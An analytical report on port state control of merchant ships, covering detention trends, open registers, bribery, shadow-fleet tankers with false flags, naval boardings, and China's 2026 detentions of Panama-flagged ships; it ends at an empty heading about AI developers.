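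The Paris MoU found no single type of deficiency that explains the increase. Problems with fire safety, the ship's structure and electrical systems, and the crew's health and welfare remain the most common. Lloyd's List's *Pandemic may have made the fleet worse, says Tokyo MOU* attributes 75 per cent of the serious deficiencies found in Asia in 2024 to poor maintenance. *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet*, a Maritime Executive article about a 2026 paper by the safety equipment supplier Survitec, reports that detentions in the Tokyo region rose from 526 in 2021 to 1,255 in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the trend because officers did fewer inspections during the pandemic. Survitec also found that most of the detained ships had been detained only once, so a small group of repeat offenders cannot account for the rise.

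Figures for flags in Europe are consistent with this. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) covers 32,206 inspections from 2014 and 2015. Ships from white-listed flags accounted for 91 per cent of these inspections, and were detained in 2.7 per cent of theirs. In the Paris MoU's figures for 2023 to 2025, their share of inspections is the same, but their detention rate is 3.2 per cent. The two sets of figures cover slightly different countries, and some flags have changed lists. If the figures are roughly comparable, ships from white-listed flags account for about three-quarters of the increase in the overall detention rate.

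A higher detention rate can mean that ships are worse, that officers are stricter, or that officers are better at choosing which ships to inspect. The Paris members have used much the same selection system since 2011, so better selection is unlikely to explain the rise since 2019. The published figures don't show whether ships got worse or officers got stricter. Freight markets make the rise even harder to interpret. Owners may postpone repairs when freight rates are low, and *On ship Detentions* (2023) assumes that they take more care when rates are high, because each day in detention then costs them more. Bijwaard and Knapp therefore adjusted for economic conditions in *Econometric analysis of ship life cycles*, which studied whether inspections prolong the lives of ships.

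### Have the open registers improved?

Malta, Cyprus and Turkey were on the Paris blacklist in the early 2000s. All three are now on the white list, as are most of the large open registers.

| Open register | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% |
| Cyprus | 2,155 | 65 | 3.0% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
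| Barbados | 957 | 39 | 4.1% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Antigua and Barbuda | 1,757 | 95 | 5.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |

These eight registers accounted for 55 per cent of all Paris inspections in the period. Their combined detention rate was 4.1 per cent, almost the same as the regional average of 4.0. The ten flags on the blacklist had 5 per cent of the inspections but 20 per cent of the detentions.

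These figures could mean that the large registers became stricter, or that the worst ships left them for other flags. In the second case, the registers' records would improve without shipping becoming any safer.

A rough calculation suggests that changes of flag cannot be the whole explanation. If every ship that now flies a blacklisted flag had stayed with one of the eight open registers and had the same inspection results, the combined detention rate of the eight would be 5.1 per cent instead of 4.1. That is still well below the 7 per cent that Paris uses as its standard, so as a group they would still qualify for the white list. The blacklisted flags have too few ships to have taken in all the bad ones. But the calculation leaves out ships that stopped coming to Europe.

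Some flags have also improved their inspection records in the United States. The trade publication Ship Technology reported that the US Coast Guard removed Cyprus, Turkey and India from its list of targeted flags after three years of better results. The Coast Guard does its own inspections and keeps its own list, so lenient European officers cannot explain the improvement.

These registers also faced pressures other than port inspections. Cyprus and Malta had to adopt EU shipping laws when they joined in 2004. But a poor grade can drive away good owners, which gives any register a commercial reason to be stricter. Most likely, the large registers did improve, partly by getting rid of ships that then continued to trade under worse flags.

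### Different ports, different results

Whether a ship is detained seems to depend a good deal on where it is inspected, though two officers inspecting the same ship on the same day should reach the same decision. *A global view on port state control* (Knapp and Franses, 2007) compared inspections from several regions between 1999 and 2004 and found that differences in the probability of detention came mainly from the port states and how they treated deficiencies.

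Results from the Indian Ocean were more reassuring. *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2009) analysed 26,515 inspections and concluded that some countries detained more ships mainly because worse ships called there. The ship's age contributed 40 per cent to the explanation of detentions, its recognised organisation 31 per cent and the place of inspection 17 per cent.

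Inspection results differ widely between countries even in the EU, where shared binding rules, a database and training should make the differences smallest. Graziano and colleagues found that the share of inspections that ended in detention ranged from zero in two countries to 11.8 per cent in another. The share in which inspectors found at least one deficiency ranged from 20 to 69 per cent. The study does not name the countries, to protect the inspectors.

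Much of this could reflect which ships call at which ports, so the researchers adjusted for each ship's type, age and flag, and for the type of inspection, but large gaps remained. A ship with the same recorded characteristics was 6.1 percentage points more likely to be detained in one country than in the comparison country, and 4.8 points less likely in another. The average detention rate was only 3.4 per cent. Unrecorded differences in maintenance could explain some of the gap. Overall, a ship's own characteristics mattered more than the country where it was inspected.

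The number of inspectors may be part of the explanation. Officers worked alone in 57 per cent of inspections and detained the ship in 1.7 per cent of those. Teams of two detained the ship in 4.3 per cent of their inspections, and teams of three or more in 13.8 per cent. A larger team can look at more of the ship in the same time, but authorities may also send more people to a ship they already suspect. An inspector's professional background made little difference. Engineers and naval architects were about one percentage point more likely to detain a ship than former deck officers.

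Strict ports are hard to tell from ports that get bad ships. *On ship Detentions*, which uses Paris data from 2010 to 2021, describes Spanish and Italian ports as especially strict. But Yang and colleagues call the south of the Paris region its weak point and say that owners deliberately ran substandard ships there. A high detention rate in Italy would fit either account.

Uneven inspections also distort the ship risk profiles and flag grades that authorities calculate from them. A ship that trades mostly with lenient ports gets a better risk profile than it deserves, and owners of bad ships can choose those ports. A flag whose ships often visit strict ports gets a worse grade than it deserves.

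Authorities have responded mainly with training. The Paris MoU runs seminars, specialised courses on tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships, and training on procedures in member countries. In 2025 it and EMSA reorganised their courses for new and experienced inspectors into modules. The EU also visits its member states on a five-year cycle to check how they carry out inspections. Appeals and review panels give owners some protection against officers who are too strict, but do nothing about lenient ones, because no owner will complain about a missed fault.

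### Bribery

Detention is so expensive that a master may be tempted to bribe the inspector with a few hundred dollars or some cartons of cigarettes to avoid it. A dishonest inspector can exploit this by threatening to detain a ship for a trivial fault or by overlooking a serious one.

The Maritime Anti-Corruption Network, which shipping companies founded in 2011, has collected tens of thousands of anonymous reports of demands for bribes in ports around the world. The reports concern customs, immigration and port officials as well as ship inspectors. They show that the problem is widespread, but not what share of inspections it affects. Reporting is voluntary, and a network with more members will receive more reports even if corruption stays the same.

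Bribery is also hard to find in inspection data. If a master bribes an officer to ignore a cracked hull, the database records a clean inspection. If the master refuses to pay and the officer detains the ship for a minor fault, the ship looks substandard in the data. A port with few detentions may therefore receive good ships, have too few officers, or have corrupt ones.

Under IMO's code of good practice, inspectors should refuse bribes and report any offers. Review panels are of little use against bribery, because a master who pays usually avoids the detention that a panel could review. Changes to how inspections are done may help more. In Argentina, companies complained for years that officials demanded money to pass a ship's holds as clean enough for grain. In 2017 the government introduced new rules with cross-checks, an electronic record and a quick way to contest decisions, and the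 network then received far fewer complaints. Those officials were hold inspectors, not port state control officers, but they had the same power to keep a ship waiting.

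## How do ships stay out of its reach?

Some masters bribe inspectors, while some owners try to avoid strict inspections altogether. The easiest way is to change the ship's papers. Moving the ship to another region costs more. Since 2022, hundreds of tankers have largely stopped using Western ports.

### Changing the flag or the surveyor

A ship's flag and its classification society both affect how often officers inspect it, so an owner with a bad record has a reason to change them. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, looked for such changes in six years of inspection records for 7,500 ships. They used bivariate probit models to estimate the chances of a change of flag and a change of society together. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag or society, and ships that had changed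 before were more likely to change again.

This fits the idea that owners are trying to escape their records, but ordinary sales could produce the same pattern. Ships are sold as they wear out, and a buyer often prefers a register and a classification society it already knows.

New papers also help a ship less than they used to. They take at most three points off its Paris risk score, and the ship's own detentions stay on record because the databases file them under its IMO number. A ship gets this seven-digit number when it is built and keeps it until it is scrapped, even if its name, owner or flag changes. SOLAS requires all but the smallest cargo ships to show the number permanently on the hull. Since 2011, Paris MoU officers have also inspected ships at anchorages, so a ship can't avoid them by waiting offshore.

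France detained the tanker *Boracay* in September 2025, and in January 2026 it reappeared under the Russian flag as the *Phoenix*. Anyone who looked up its IMO number could see that it was the same ship. *Flags of inconvenience*, a report by the think tank Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), used Equasis and IMO records to trace the owners and flags of 590 tankers over time.

Fraud is still possible, and a few tankers have broadcast the identification numbers of ships that had already been scrapped. Someone watching a tracking website can't catch this, but an officer on the quay can by comparing the ship's papers with its hull.

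### Moving to another region

A Paris ban applies only in the ports of Paris members, not under the other eight regional agreements, so a banned ship can keep trading in West Africa, for example.

Whether moving a ship pays depends largely on how long it will stay in service. Suppose a cargo ship needs $2 million of repairs to pass inspection in Europe, where it earns $2,000 a day more than it would elsewhere. If it will sail for another ten years, access to Europe is worth $7.3 million and the owner should repair it. If it will be scrapped in two years, access is worth less than $1.5 million and the owner is better off moving it. The ships that leave are therefore likely to be old and in poor condition, and they take their risk of an accident to another coast.

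Nobody knows how many owners avoid a region's inspections by sending their ships elsewhere. A regional database records only the ships that visit its ports, so when a bad ship leaves, it drops out of the figures and the region's record improves. Yang and colleagues suspected such moves in 2010, but a fall in detentions can't show where the ships went. Researchers would have to track individual ships between regions before and after a detention to find out.

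The Paris MoU reports that the regional agreements shared more information in 2025. This helps an officer in Lagos recognise a ship with a bad record in Europe, but it doesn't give the officer's agency more staff or a reason to turn away a ship carrying cargo the country needs.

### A trade that does not need Western ports

A shadow fleet is a group of tankers, often old and poorly insured, that carry sanctioned oil outside normal oversight. Iran, Venezuela and North Korea have used such ships for years, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, but their economies are fairly small. The fleet grew quickly after December 2022, when the G7 countries and their allies barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude oil sold for more than $60 a barrel. To sell above that price, Russia needed tankers that didn't depend on those companies.

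The Atlantic Council puts the earlier fleet at about 200 ships. Between January 2021 and November 2023, more than 1,600 tankers worked in what it calls the "opaque market". The second figure includes every ship that took part at any point in that period, so the fleet probably grew less than the two figures suggest.

Estimates of the shadow fleet's share of Russian exports also differ. CREA's *June 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) found that sanctioned shadow tankers carried 54 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil that month and unsanctioned ones about 3 per cent. France's defence minister has put the fleet's share at about 80 per cent, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*. The minister may have used a wider definition or a different period. In May, 93 per cent of the shadow tankers carrying Russian crude were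 over 15 years old, according to *Vessels with false or unknown flags have virtually disappeared* (Kravtsev, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026).

A tanker can load near St Petersburg and sail past Denmark, Britain, France and Spain to a refinery in western India without entering a port in any of those four countries. The Paris members have suspended Russia, where the voyage starts. In its 2025 report, the Paris MoU acknowledges that ships operating outside legitimate oversight may be substandard and may pass its members' coasts without making port calls. It writes that such ships "fall outside our regular risk-based port State control system".

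The voyage still ends in an Indian port. India belongs to the Indian Ocean memorandum, so an Indian officer could inspect and detain the tanker. But India's imports of Russian crude reached a record in June 2026, when it bought €4.5 billion worth. Detentions would hold up its own supply, and any port state that badly wants the cargo has the same reason to be lenient.

The countries along the route bear much of the risk. In March 2026 the *Arctic Metagaz*, a Russian-registered gas carrier, suffered an explosion in the Mediterranean while carrying 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas. It drifted for more than a month. Russia sent no salvage operation, so Libya, Malta and Italy had to deal with the ship.

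### Port bans and false flags

The EU has put 677 tankers on its sanctions list and the United Kingdom 655, by EU Insider's count. Each bars the ships on its list from its ports, and the EU also forbids its companies to insure, finance or service them. The port ban alone has little effect on a tanker that had already stopped calling there.

The lists have had more effect on registers. CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) reports that Barbados and Palau removed all sanctioned shadow tankers after pressure from Western governments, and that Panama has cut the number on its register by almost two-thirds since May 2025. Panama probably gave way because its other ships need European ports. The EU and the United Kingdom also sanctioned the company that runs the Comoros register, and registrations of shadow tankers there collapsed within months.

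Owners responded to sanctions by changing flags more often. An article in The Maritime Executive on CREA's findings describes 72 tankers that later joined the Russian register. Once sanctioned, they took a new flag every three to four months on average, about three times as often as before.

When genuine registers turned them away, many owners used a false flag, a registration that the named country never granted or has withdrawn. Windward, a maritime data company, has identified 22 fraudulent registries, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*. Some issue papers in the name of countries that have no international register, and others imitate real registers. Other ships claim a genuine flag without any registration. About 90 per cent of tankers using fraudulent registries are under Western sanctions.

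False papers undermine port inspections too, because officers start from a ship's certificates. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that the Paris committee decided in May 2026 to develop guidance on how officers should handle suspected fraud. An officer can ask the government named on a certificate whether it issued the document, but this helps only if the ship comes to port. The committee referred to the "inherent limitations" of port inspections against ships that deliberately avoid its members' ports.

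### Why a warship needs a different legal basis

An officer in Rotterdam may board a ship under any flag, but on the high seas a naval officer normally needs Panama's consent to board a tanker with a valid Panamanian registration, even if it is badly rusted.

A ship without nationality has no flag state whose consent a navy would need. Article 110 of the law of the sea convention lets a warship board a ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship has no nationality. The Council of the European Union's *Declaration of the European Union and its Member States* (2025) adds that the same right applies in exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. It also argues that stateless ships have no right of innocent passage through territorial waters. In January 2026, 14 European countries warned that they might treat a ship with several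 flags or an unclear one as stateless, according to gCaptain, a shipping news site.

A warship's officers visit another ship to establish its nationality, so they look mainly at its registration papers. This rule lets them board a tanker for flying a false flag, but not for having broken steering gear.

Governments disagree about what they may do once they find that a ship is stateless. The EU declaration allows "appropriate measures" under international and national law, which leaves much to each country's own legislation. Two boardings in the Indian Ocean in late 2026 had different outcomes.

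The French navy stopped the *DF Peak*, a tanker built in 2006, about 450 nautical miles south of the French island of Réunion. The tanker's claimed flag was Benin's, but its Equasis record marked that flag as false. The Maritime Executive's *France Releases Stateless Tanker DF Peak After $1M Fine* (2026) reports that the navy escorted the ship to Réunion, where the authorities detained it for six weeks and took the captain into custody. A court convicted the owner of failing to prove the ship's nationality, and local media put the fine at $1 million. The authorities released the ship after the owner paid, while the owner was still looking for a new flag.

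On 1 December the EU's naval force made its first such boarding, of the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea, about 70 nautical miles off Oman. The ship was on the EU's sanctions list and had no cargo. According to EUNAVFOR's *Flag Verification Boarding Conducted by Operation Atalanta Forces*, the boarding team examined and photographed the ship's papers, and the force then confirmed that the ship had no flag. The force let it continue its voyage. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) points out that the right to check a ship's nationality does not automatically include a right to seize it for breaking sanctions.

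France could bring the *DF Peak* to a French port and apply a French law, but the EU force was far from any EU port and has no courts of its own. It named further sanctions and a warning to the ship's destination port as possible next steps. If that port is in a country that wants the tanker's business, the warning may have little effect.

### What a boarding costs

A port inspection needs only an officer or two, and the ship comes to them. ABC News' *EU naval force boards vessel in the Indian Ocean* (2026) reports that the EU force used a frigate, a helicopter, two boats, and special forces who slid down ropes to the deck to check the papers of one empty tanker at sea, the *Soufia 1*. The force also needed intelligence from maritime agencies and companies to pick the right ship. The frigate's main job is to patrol against pirates, and it couldn't do that while it dealt with the tanker.

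In the first half of 2026, European authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in European waters. Paris MoU inspectors average 45 inspections a day, so they carry out that many in about seven hours. Boardings can also be dangerous. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes in *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?* that some shadow tankers pass through the English Channel with military escorts.

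The shipowner may be able to bear the cost of a fine and detention. The 72 tankers that later joined the Russian register had carried €7.5 billion of Russian fuel by the end of June 2026, or about €104 million each. The shipowner earns only the freight, but the seller of such valuable cargoes can afford to pay enough freight to cover an occasional fine. Losing the ship would deter owners much more than six weeks of detention.

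### From false flags to the Russian flag

According to CREA, the number of falsely flagged shadow tankers in the Russian trade fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026. Kravtsev and colleagues found that such ships had almost disappeared from Russia's Baltic shipments. Yet 71 per cent of the tankers that carried Russian crude in May still belonged to the shadow fleet. Many owners had therefore changed their ships' flags but stayed in the trade.

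Many of them went to the Russian register, which 107 ships joined between January 2025 and June 2026. When they joined, 87 per cent of these ships were already under sanctions, and 56 per cent of the 107 had flown at least one false flag between being sanctioned and joining. The register grew from 280 ships to 382.

CREA credits the detentions for the fall in false flags. They probably contributed, but the most ships joined the Russian register in December 2025, when 25 did so, after France had detained the *Boracay* but before most of the detentions of 2026. Fear of detention may have prompted some owners to switch, and others had run out of registers that would take them. RUSI gives both reasons. Only three ships joined in June 2026, which The Maritime Executive attributes mainly to a draft Russian decree that would limit the age of ships on the register.

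Switching to the Russian flag makes tankers harder to board. *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, notes that every successful boarding up to July 2026 relied on a missing or false flag as its legal ground. A genuine Russian registration removes that ground. ICDS also sees a benefit for Europe, because Russia had used other countries' flags to avoid responsibility for the tankers and can no longer deny its connection with them. CREA is less hopeful and points to the *Arctic Metagaz*, for which Russia was legally responsible as flag state. That is only one case, but it suggests that a Russian flag does little to protect the countries along the route.

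Outside the Russian trade, false flags have continued to spread. The IMO listed 470 falsely flagged ships of all kinds at the end of 2025 and 587 by early December 2026. Windward estimates that about 430 tankers work in the Iranian trade and that 62 per cent of them, or roughly 270, fly false flags. European navies have concentrated on Russia's exports, so operators in other trades have had less to fear from them.

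On 4 December 2026, France and the United Kingdom hosted a conference of about 40 countries in Paris, where many promised to board and inspect more shadow tankers. gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026) reports that they will also share intelligence, and that some plan to require insurance reports from tankers that pass through their waters. EU Insider counts fewer signatories than gCaptain, listing 17 states, Ukraine and the EU. The joint statement gives no new legal power to seize ships and sets no timetable, and the United States is not on the published list of supporters.

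The insurance reports have a similar weakness. Under the EU's 2025 declaration, coastal states may ask passing ships for insurance information but promise to examine it only for ships that call at their ports. It would therefore be hard to stop a tanker that sends a worthless certificate and sails on.

EU diplomats have also begun talks with flag states to make high-seas inspections easier, according to *The results and limits of European states' interventions*, from the Polish research institute PISM. If a flag state agreed in advance, a navy could board that state's ships without showing that they were stateless. Such agreements might work with Panama or Cameroon, but Russia has no reason to sign one.

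### Who needs the inspecting ports?

Port state control constrains shipowners only as far as they need the ports that inspect their ships. A port state can threaten to ban a ship, but the owner would lose only the difference between what the ship earns there and what it could earn elsewhere. A container line between Shanghai and Rotterdam has no substitute for European ports, but a tanker carrying Russian oil to India loses almost nothing if Europe bans it, because neither the seller nor the buyer requires a clean European record.

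Few owners have such an alternative. Paris officers inspected about 14,500 individual ships in 2025, more than 20 times the number of tankers on the EU's list. The shadow fleet could grow so large because a major oil exporter had lost many of its usual customers and other large countries were willing to buy its oil. Most cargoes have no such market outside the inspected ports.

Russia hasn't fully replaced Western shipping. In June 2026, tankers owned or insured by companies in the G7 and allied countries carried 43 per cent of its seaborne oil. Those ships may need a European port for their next cargo, so their owners still have to care what an inspector there would find.

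## What stops a port state from using inspections for political ends?

The more an owner needs a port, the more harm that port's government can do by detaining the owner's ships, even in a dispute unrelated to safety. The Tokyo memorandum's members have several safeguards against this, but the safeguards did little for Panama in 2026, when China detained about 500 Panamanian ships during a dispute over two ports. Published inspection results showed the pattern within weeks, but detentions fell only when the two governments were negotiating.

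### The dispute over Panamanian ships

Panama Ports Company, part of the Hong Kong group CK Hutchison, held a concession from 1997 to run Balboa and Cristóbal, the ports at either end of the Panama Canal. On 30 January 2026, Panama's Supreme Court struck down the legal basis of the concession. The ruling followed an audit that alleged irregularities, according to *Statement of Chairman DiBella on China's Detention of Panama-Flagged Vessels* (DiBella, 2026). Panama then put subsidiaries of the shipping companies Maersk and MSC in charge of the ports for 18 months. CK Hutchison is seeking more than $2 billion in damages.

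China's transport ministry summoned Maersk and MSC to Beijing, and the state-owned carrier COSCO stopped calling at Balboa. In March, Chinese officers began detaining far more Panamanian ships. A Reuters report by Baertlein (2026), *China detaining Panama-flagged ships amid battle over port control, FMC says*, cites a count of nearly 70 detentions between 8 and 26 March.

The January and March counts in the table come from The Rio Times' *U.S. and 5 Allies Warn China Over Panama Ship Detentions*. The other figures come from Newsroom Panama's *China Loosens Controls on Panamanian-Flagged Ships* (2026), which cites Tokyo MOU records. A dash means neither outlet gives a figure.

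| Month in 2026 | Panamanian ships detained in China | Share of inspections that ended in detention |
|---|---|---|
| January | 25 | – |
| March | 91 | 21% |
| April | – | 35% |
| May | 140 | 37% |
| June | – | 25% |
| July (published on the 23rd) | 16 | 10% |

Laura DiBella chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates shipping in American foreign trade. In the March statement, DiBella wrote that the detentions far exceeded historical norms, that officers were acting on "informal directives", and that the aim appeared to be punishing Panama. The statement gave DiBella's personal views, not the commission's, and included no evidence of the directives. Marine Link's *Concerns Raised by Repeated Chinese Detentions of Panama-Flagged Vessels* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio also raised concerns on 2 April. The United States and five Latin American and Caribbean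 countries later issued a joint statement supporting Panama, which Beijing dismissed as a smear.

In early July, DiBella wrote in *Statement of Chairman DiBella on China's Continuing Detentions of Panama-Flagged Vessels* that the inspections had continued "with no sign of abatement". By then, the share of inspections ending in detention had been falling for a month. On 7 July, American ambassador Warren Stephens told the IMO Council, its executive body, that China used its maritime power to coerce and punish other countries. The Maritime Executive's *China Again Refutes US Claims of Maritime Coercion Against Panama* reports that Stephens asked IMO to pay more attention to the problem. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation on 13 July.

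Ten days later, the July count had reached 16 detentions. At that pace, the whole month would have had about 22, close to the earlier average of 21. La Prensa's *Disminuye retención de buques de bandera panameña en puertos chinos* (2026) links the fall to improving diplomatic relations between Panama and China, and Newsroom Panama links it to their talks on renewing a maritime transport agreement.

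On 18 November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose advice to Congress is not binding, called the detentions "economic coercion" and recommended sanctions. *US Committee Urges Sanctions Over China's Detention of Panama-Flagged Ships* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) gives the commission's estimate of 500 affected ships. The article calls May's 140 cases "inspections", but they must be detentions, since Chinese officers probably inspect more than 200 Panamanian ships in an ordinary month.

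The commission also concluded that the campaign drove more than 80 ships from the Panamanian register in April and another 150 in May. *Las detenciones en puertos chinos golpean al registro de naves panameño* (Jiménez, 2026) reports that Panamanian officials attribute the register's decline to a policy of preferring quality to quantity, while industry specialists blame the detentions. Both may be right, but the policy does not explain why departures rose just after the detentions did. The Maritime Executive's *FMC Chair Concerned China is Weaponizing Inspections of Panama-Flag Ships* adds that Chinese owners were the largest group to change flag, mostly to the Bahamas and the Marshall Islands. Owners can escape this kind of pressure by re-registering their ships, but Panama then loses the fees.

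### China's case

China says it was responding to accidents. *China's port state control inspections on Panama-flagged vessels* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports figures the foreign ministry gave on 13 July. Panamanian ships made up less than 20 per cent of the foreign ships that had called at Chinese ports since January, but caused around 50 per cent of the accidents and of the resulting deaths and disappearances. No other flag had as many serious accidents in Chinese waters. Several of these accidents were collisions with fishing boats.

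The ministry argues that port states supervise foreign ships mainly through inspections, that its own inspections follow Chinese law and the international conventions, and that they do not target any flag. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador to the United States, made the same argument in Panama on 23 June and said the inspections were carried out from a sense of responsibility for people's safety.

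If the ministry's figures are right, Panamanian ships were about four times as likely as other foreign ships to cause an accident, and a port state that ignored such a record would be neglecting its duty. Panama's record was also worse than average before the dispute. In 2025, 4.5 per cent of inspections of its ships in the Tokyo region ended in detention, compared with 3.5 per cent for all flags.

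### What the numbers can and cannot settle

The ministry gave percentages but not the number of accidents, which is needed to judge whether the result could be due to chance. Suppose Panamanian ships caused three of six accidents. A flag with 20 per cent of the traffic and an ordinary safety record would cause at least that many about 10 per cent of the time. The same flag would cause at least ten of 20 accidents less than 1 per cent of the time. An accident rate should also account for the type of ship and how long it spends in crowded fishing grounds, and in a collision the fishing boat may be at fault.

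The inspection figures show beyond reasonable doubt that China treated Panamanian ships differently from before. The Maritime Executive's *China Denies Targeting Panama-Flagged Ships for Increased Inspections* reports that inspections doubled in March. When officers inspect twice as many ships, they normally have to include better ones, so the share they detain should fall. Instead it rose to 37 per cent in May, compared with 7 per cent for all foreign ships in China in 2025. It is more likely that officers became much stricter with Panamanian ships than that they became much better at finding the bad ones.

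The timing makes it less likely that the stricter treatment was an honest response to accidents, though it still could have been. Detentions rose about five weeks after the court ruling and fell during talks with Panama. On 13 July the ministry was still citing accident figures to defend the inspections, although officers were already back to detaining about as many ships as usual. It's hard to see how owners could have fixed a fleet of more than 8,000 ships in two months, even if they made repairs or moved the worst ships to other flags.

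Ambassador Xie denied any retaliation, but in the same speech he urged Panama to "correct its mistakes" over the ports. That remark and the timing of the detentions make political pressure the most likely explanation, though they do not prove that China ordered the detentions as a punishment. A written order would settle the question, but none is public.

The inspection reports could provide a further test. Ships often hit fishing boats because the crew is tired or keeps a poor lookout, so if China was trying to prevent collisions, its officers should have recorded many more faults in navigation equipment, crew qualifications and hours of rest. A rise mainly in faulty fire dampers and lifeboats would fit that explanation less well. Researchers could also check how Japanese and South Korean officers rated the same ships that spring, and whether China detained more Liberian ships in the same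 months.

### How many detentions would downgrade Panama?

A detention in Shanghai counts against the ship throughout the Tokyo region, and one member could lower a flag's grade by detaining enough of its ships.

From 2023 to 2025, the Tokyo MOU recorded 26,416 inspections of Panamanian ships and 1,198 detentions. Under the formula for grading flags, Panama would have dropped from the high list to the medium list at 1,781 detentions and to the low list at 1,918. One member could therefore have moved Panama down one list with 583 more detentions, or two lists with 720 more.

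The next grades cover 2024 to 2026. If officers inspect as many Panamanian ships in 2026 as in 2025, Panama will lose its high grade at 1,109 detentions this year, 663 more than in 2025. China's campaign added roughly 400 detentions to the normal number, so it was probably too small to downgrade Panama by itself. At May's pace, the campaign would have needed about six months to do so.

If Panama were on the medium list, no Panamanian ship could be classed as low risk, so the best ones would be due for inspection about twice as often throughout the region. If it were on the low list, its ships would also get higher risk scores, and some would become high risk.

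Panama's large fleet partly protects it. Cyprus, however, would have lost its high grade with 25 more detentions over the three years. The United Kingdom would have lost its high grade with five more, and Chinese officers could detain that many British ships in a week.

The lenient standard of 7 per cent protects Panama too. If the formula that the Tokyo members introduce in 2028 used 5 per cent instead, 231 more detentions than in 2025 would put Panama on the low list, and China's campaign would have put it there. A stricter standard would identify bad flags better, but it would also give a hostile port state more power over the grades.

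China has more influence on these grades than any other member. In 2025 it carried out 28 per cent of the region's inspections and 55 per cent of its detentions. Strict inspections of foreign ships lower the grades of other flags but not China's own, which is the best in the region.

### American uses of port access

The United States also uses access to its ports for purposes other than safety. In October 2025 it began charging fees on ships built in China, and higher ones on ships that Chinese companies own or operate, to weaken China's position in shipbuilding. The fee for a Chinese-owned ship was $50 per net ton, a measure of the space available for cargo and passengers, or $2.5 million per voyage for a ship of 50,000 net tons. China responded with fees on American ships. Both governments suspended their fees in November 2025, and the suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless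 they extended it. Marvin (2026), a former managing director of the Federal Maritime Commission, predicted in July on the blog *Lucy Marvin's Maritime Musings* that the issue would reach a critical point in November.

The American government also threatened countries over a vote at the IMO. In October 2025, members met to decide on the Net-Zero Framework, which would make ships pay for greenhouse gas emissions above set limits. Days before the vote, the United States warned supporters of the plan that it might charge their ships port fees or bar them from American ports, restrict visas for crews, and impose sanctions on officials. The members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The threats probably changed some votes, but Saudi Arabia and other oil producers opposed the plan for their own reasons. In the summer of 2026, the Federal Maritime Commission still described the framework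 as "currently under consideration".

These measures are not port state control, because the United States did not claim that the ships were unsafe. A fee does not appear on a ship's safety record, and other governments can argue about its stated purpose. A detention on false grounds does more lasting damage to the inspection system, because officers, charterers and insurers in other countries rely on the record. The difference may not matter much to the countries under pressure, though, since a small flag state that depends on American trade had as much reason to give way in October 2025 as Panama had in May 2026.

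The United States could also retaliate for the detentions by restricting port access. Marvin lists measures the Federal Maritime Commission may take when a foreign government harms American shipping, including limits on Chinese carriers' access to US ports, caps on their cargo, and large fees. Such measures might deter China from repeating the detentions, but they would also make it more normal to use ports as a weapon.

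### How the safeguards performed

Common criteria are the first safeguard. The Tokyo memorandum, like the Paris one, rules out discrimination by flag, but it is not legally binding, and a member can inspect more ships than the risk profiles indicate. Detention also depends on an officer's judgement. In 2025, Chinese officers found at least one deficiency in 95 per cent of their inspections, compared with 54 per cent for the other members together. An officer looking for a reason to detain a ship will therefore usually have a deficiency to start from. In the Panama case, the criteria did not prevent a large and sudden change in one country's treatment of Panama-flagged ships.

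Publishing inspection results was the most effective check on political inspections. The Tokyo MOU's public records let analysts at Lloyd's List Intelligence notice the increase in detentions in March and tell when it ended. Panama and its allies could use figures from a database to which China itself reports. But publicity also harms the victims, because charterers and insurers see the same detentions and may not ask why they happened.

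Detention review panels are poorly suited to a campaign like this. A panel looks at one ship at a time and asks whether its faults justified the detention. If a lifeboat engine would not start, the detention stands, even if the officer went aboard for political reasons. Panama would have had to bring hundreds of cases, and China could have ignored the panel's opinions. The Tokyo MOU's report for 2025 mentions that officials discussed the panel's cases but does not give the outcomes, so even a series of opinions against China might have attracted little attention. Panama took its complaint to the Organization of American States and IMO, which could publicize it but could not release a ship.

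The right to compensation for undue delay is just as hard to use. The owner would normally have to sue the Chinese authorities in a Chinese court and show that the detention was unjustified, which is difficult if the ship had any serious fault. A company that wants to keep trading with China also has reason not to sue. No owner is known to have won compensation for the 2026 detentions.

Panama itself might have a claim under article 227 of the law of the sea convention, which forbids states to discriminate "in form or in fact" against another country's ships. The words "in fact" cover inspections that are neutral on paper but aimed at one flag. However, the article applies only to the part of the convention on protecting the marine environment, and most detentions concern fire safety, lifesaving equipment and other matters outside that part. A case would also take years, while ships were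 leaving Panama's register within weeks.

Panama's shipping industry hopes the agreement with China will protect the country's ships. Jiménez reports that specialists want the government to renew the treaty, which gives Panama most-favoured-nation status, a promise of treatment as good as any other country's. Renewal would give Panama a clearer legal basis for objecting if China singled out its ships again. But China can decide whether to renew the treaty, so it could deny Panama that protection.

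## How do importing markets already control foreign AI developers?

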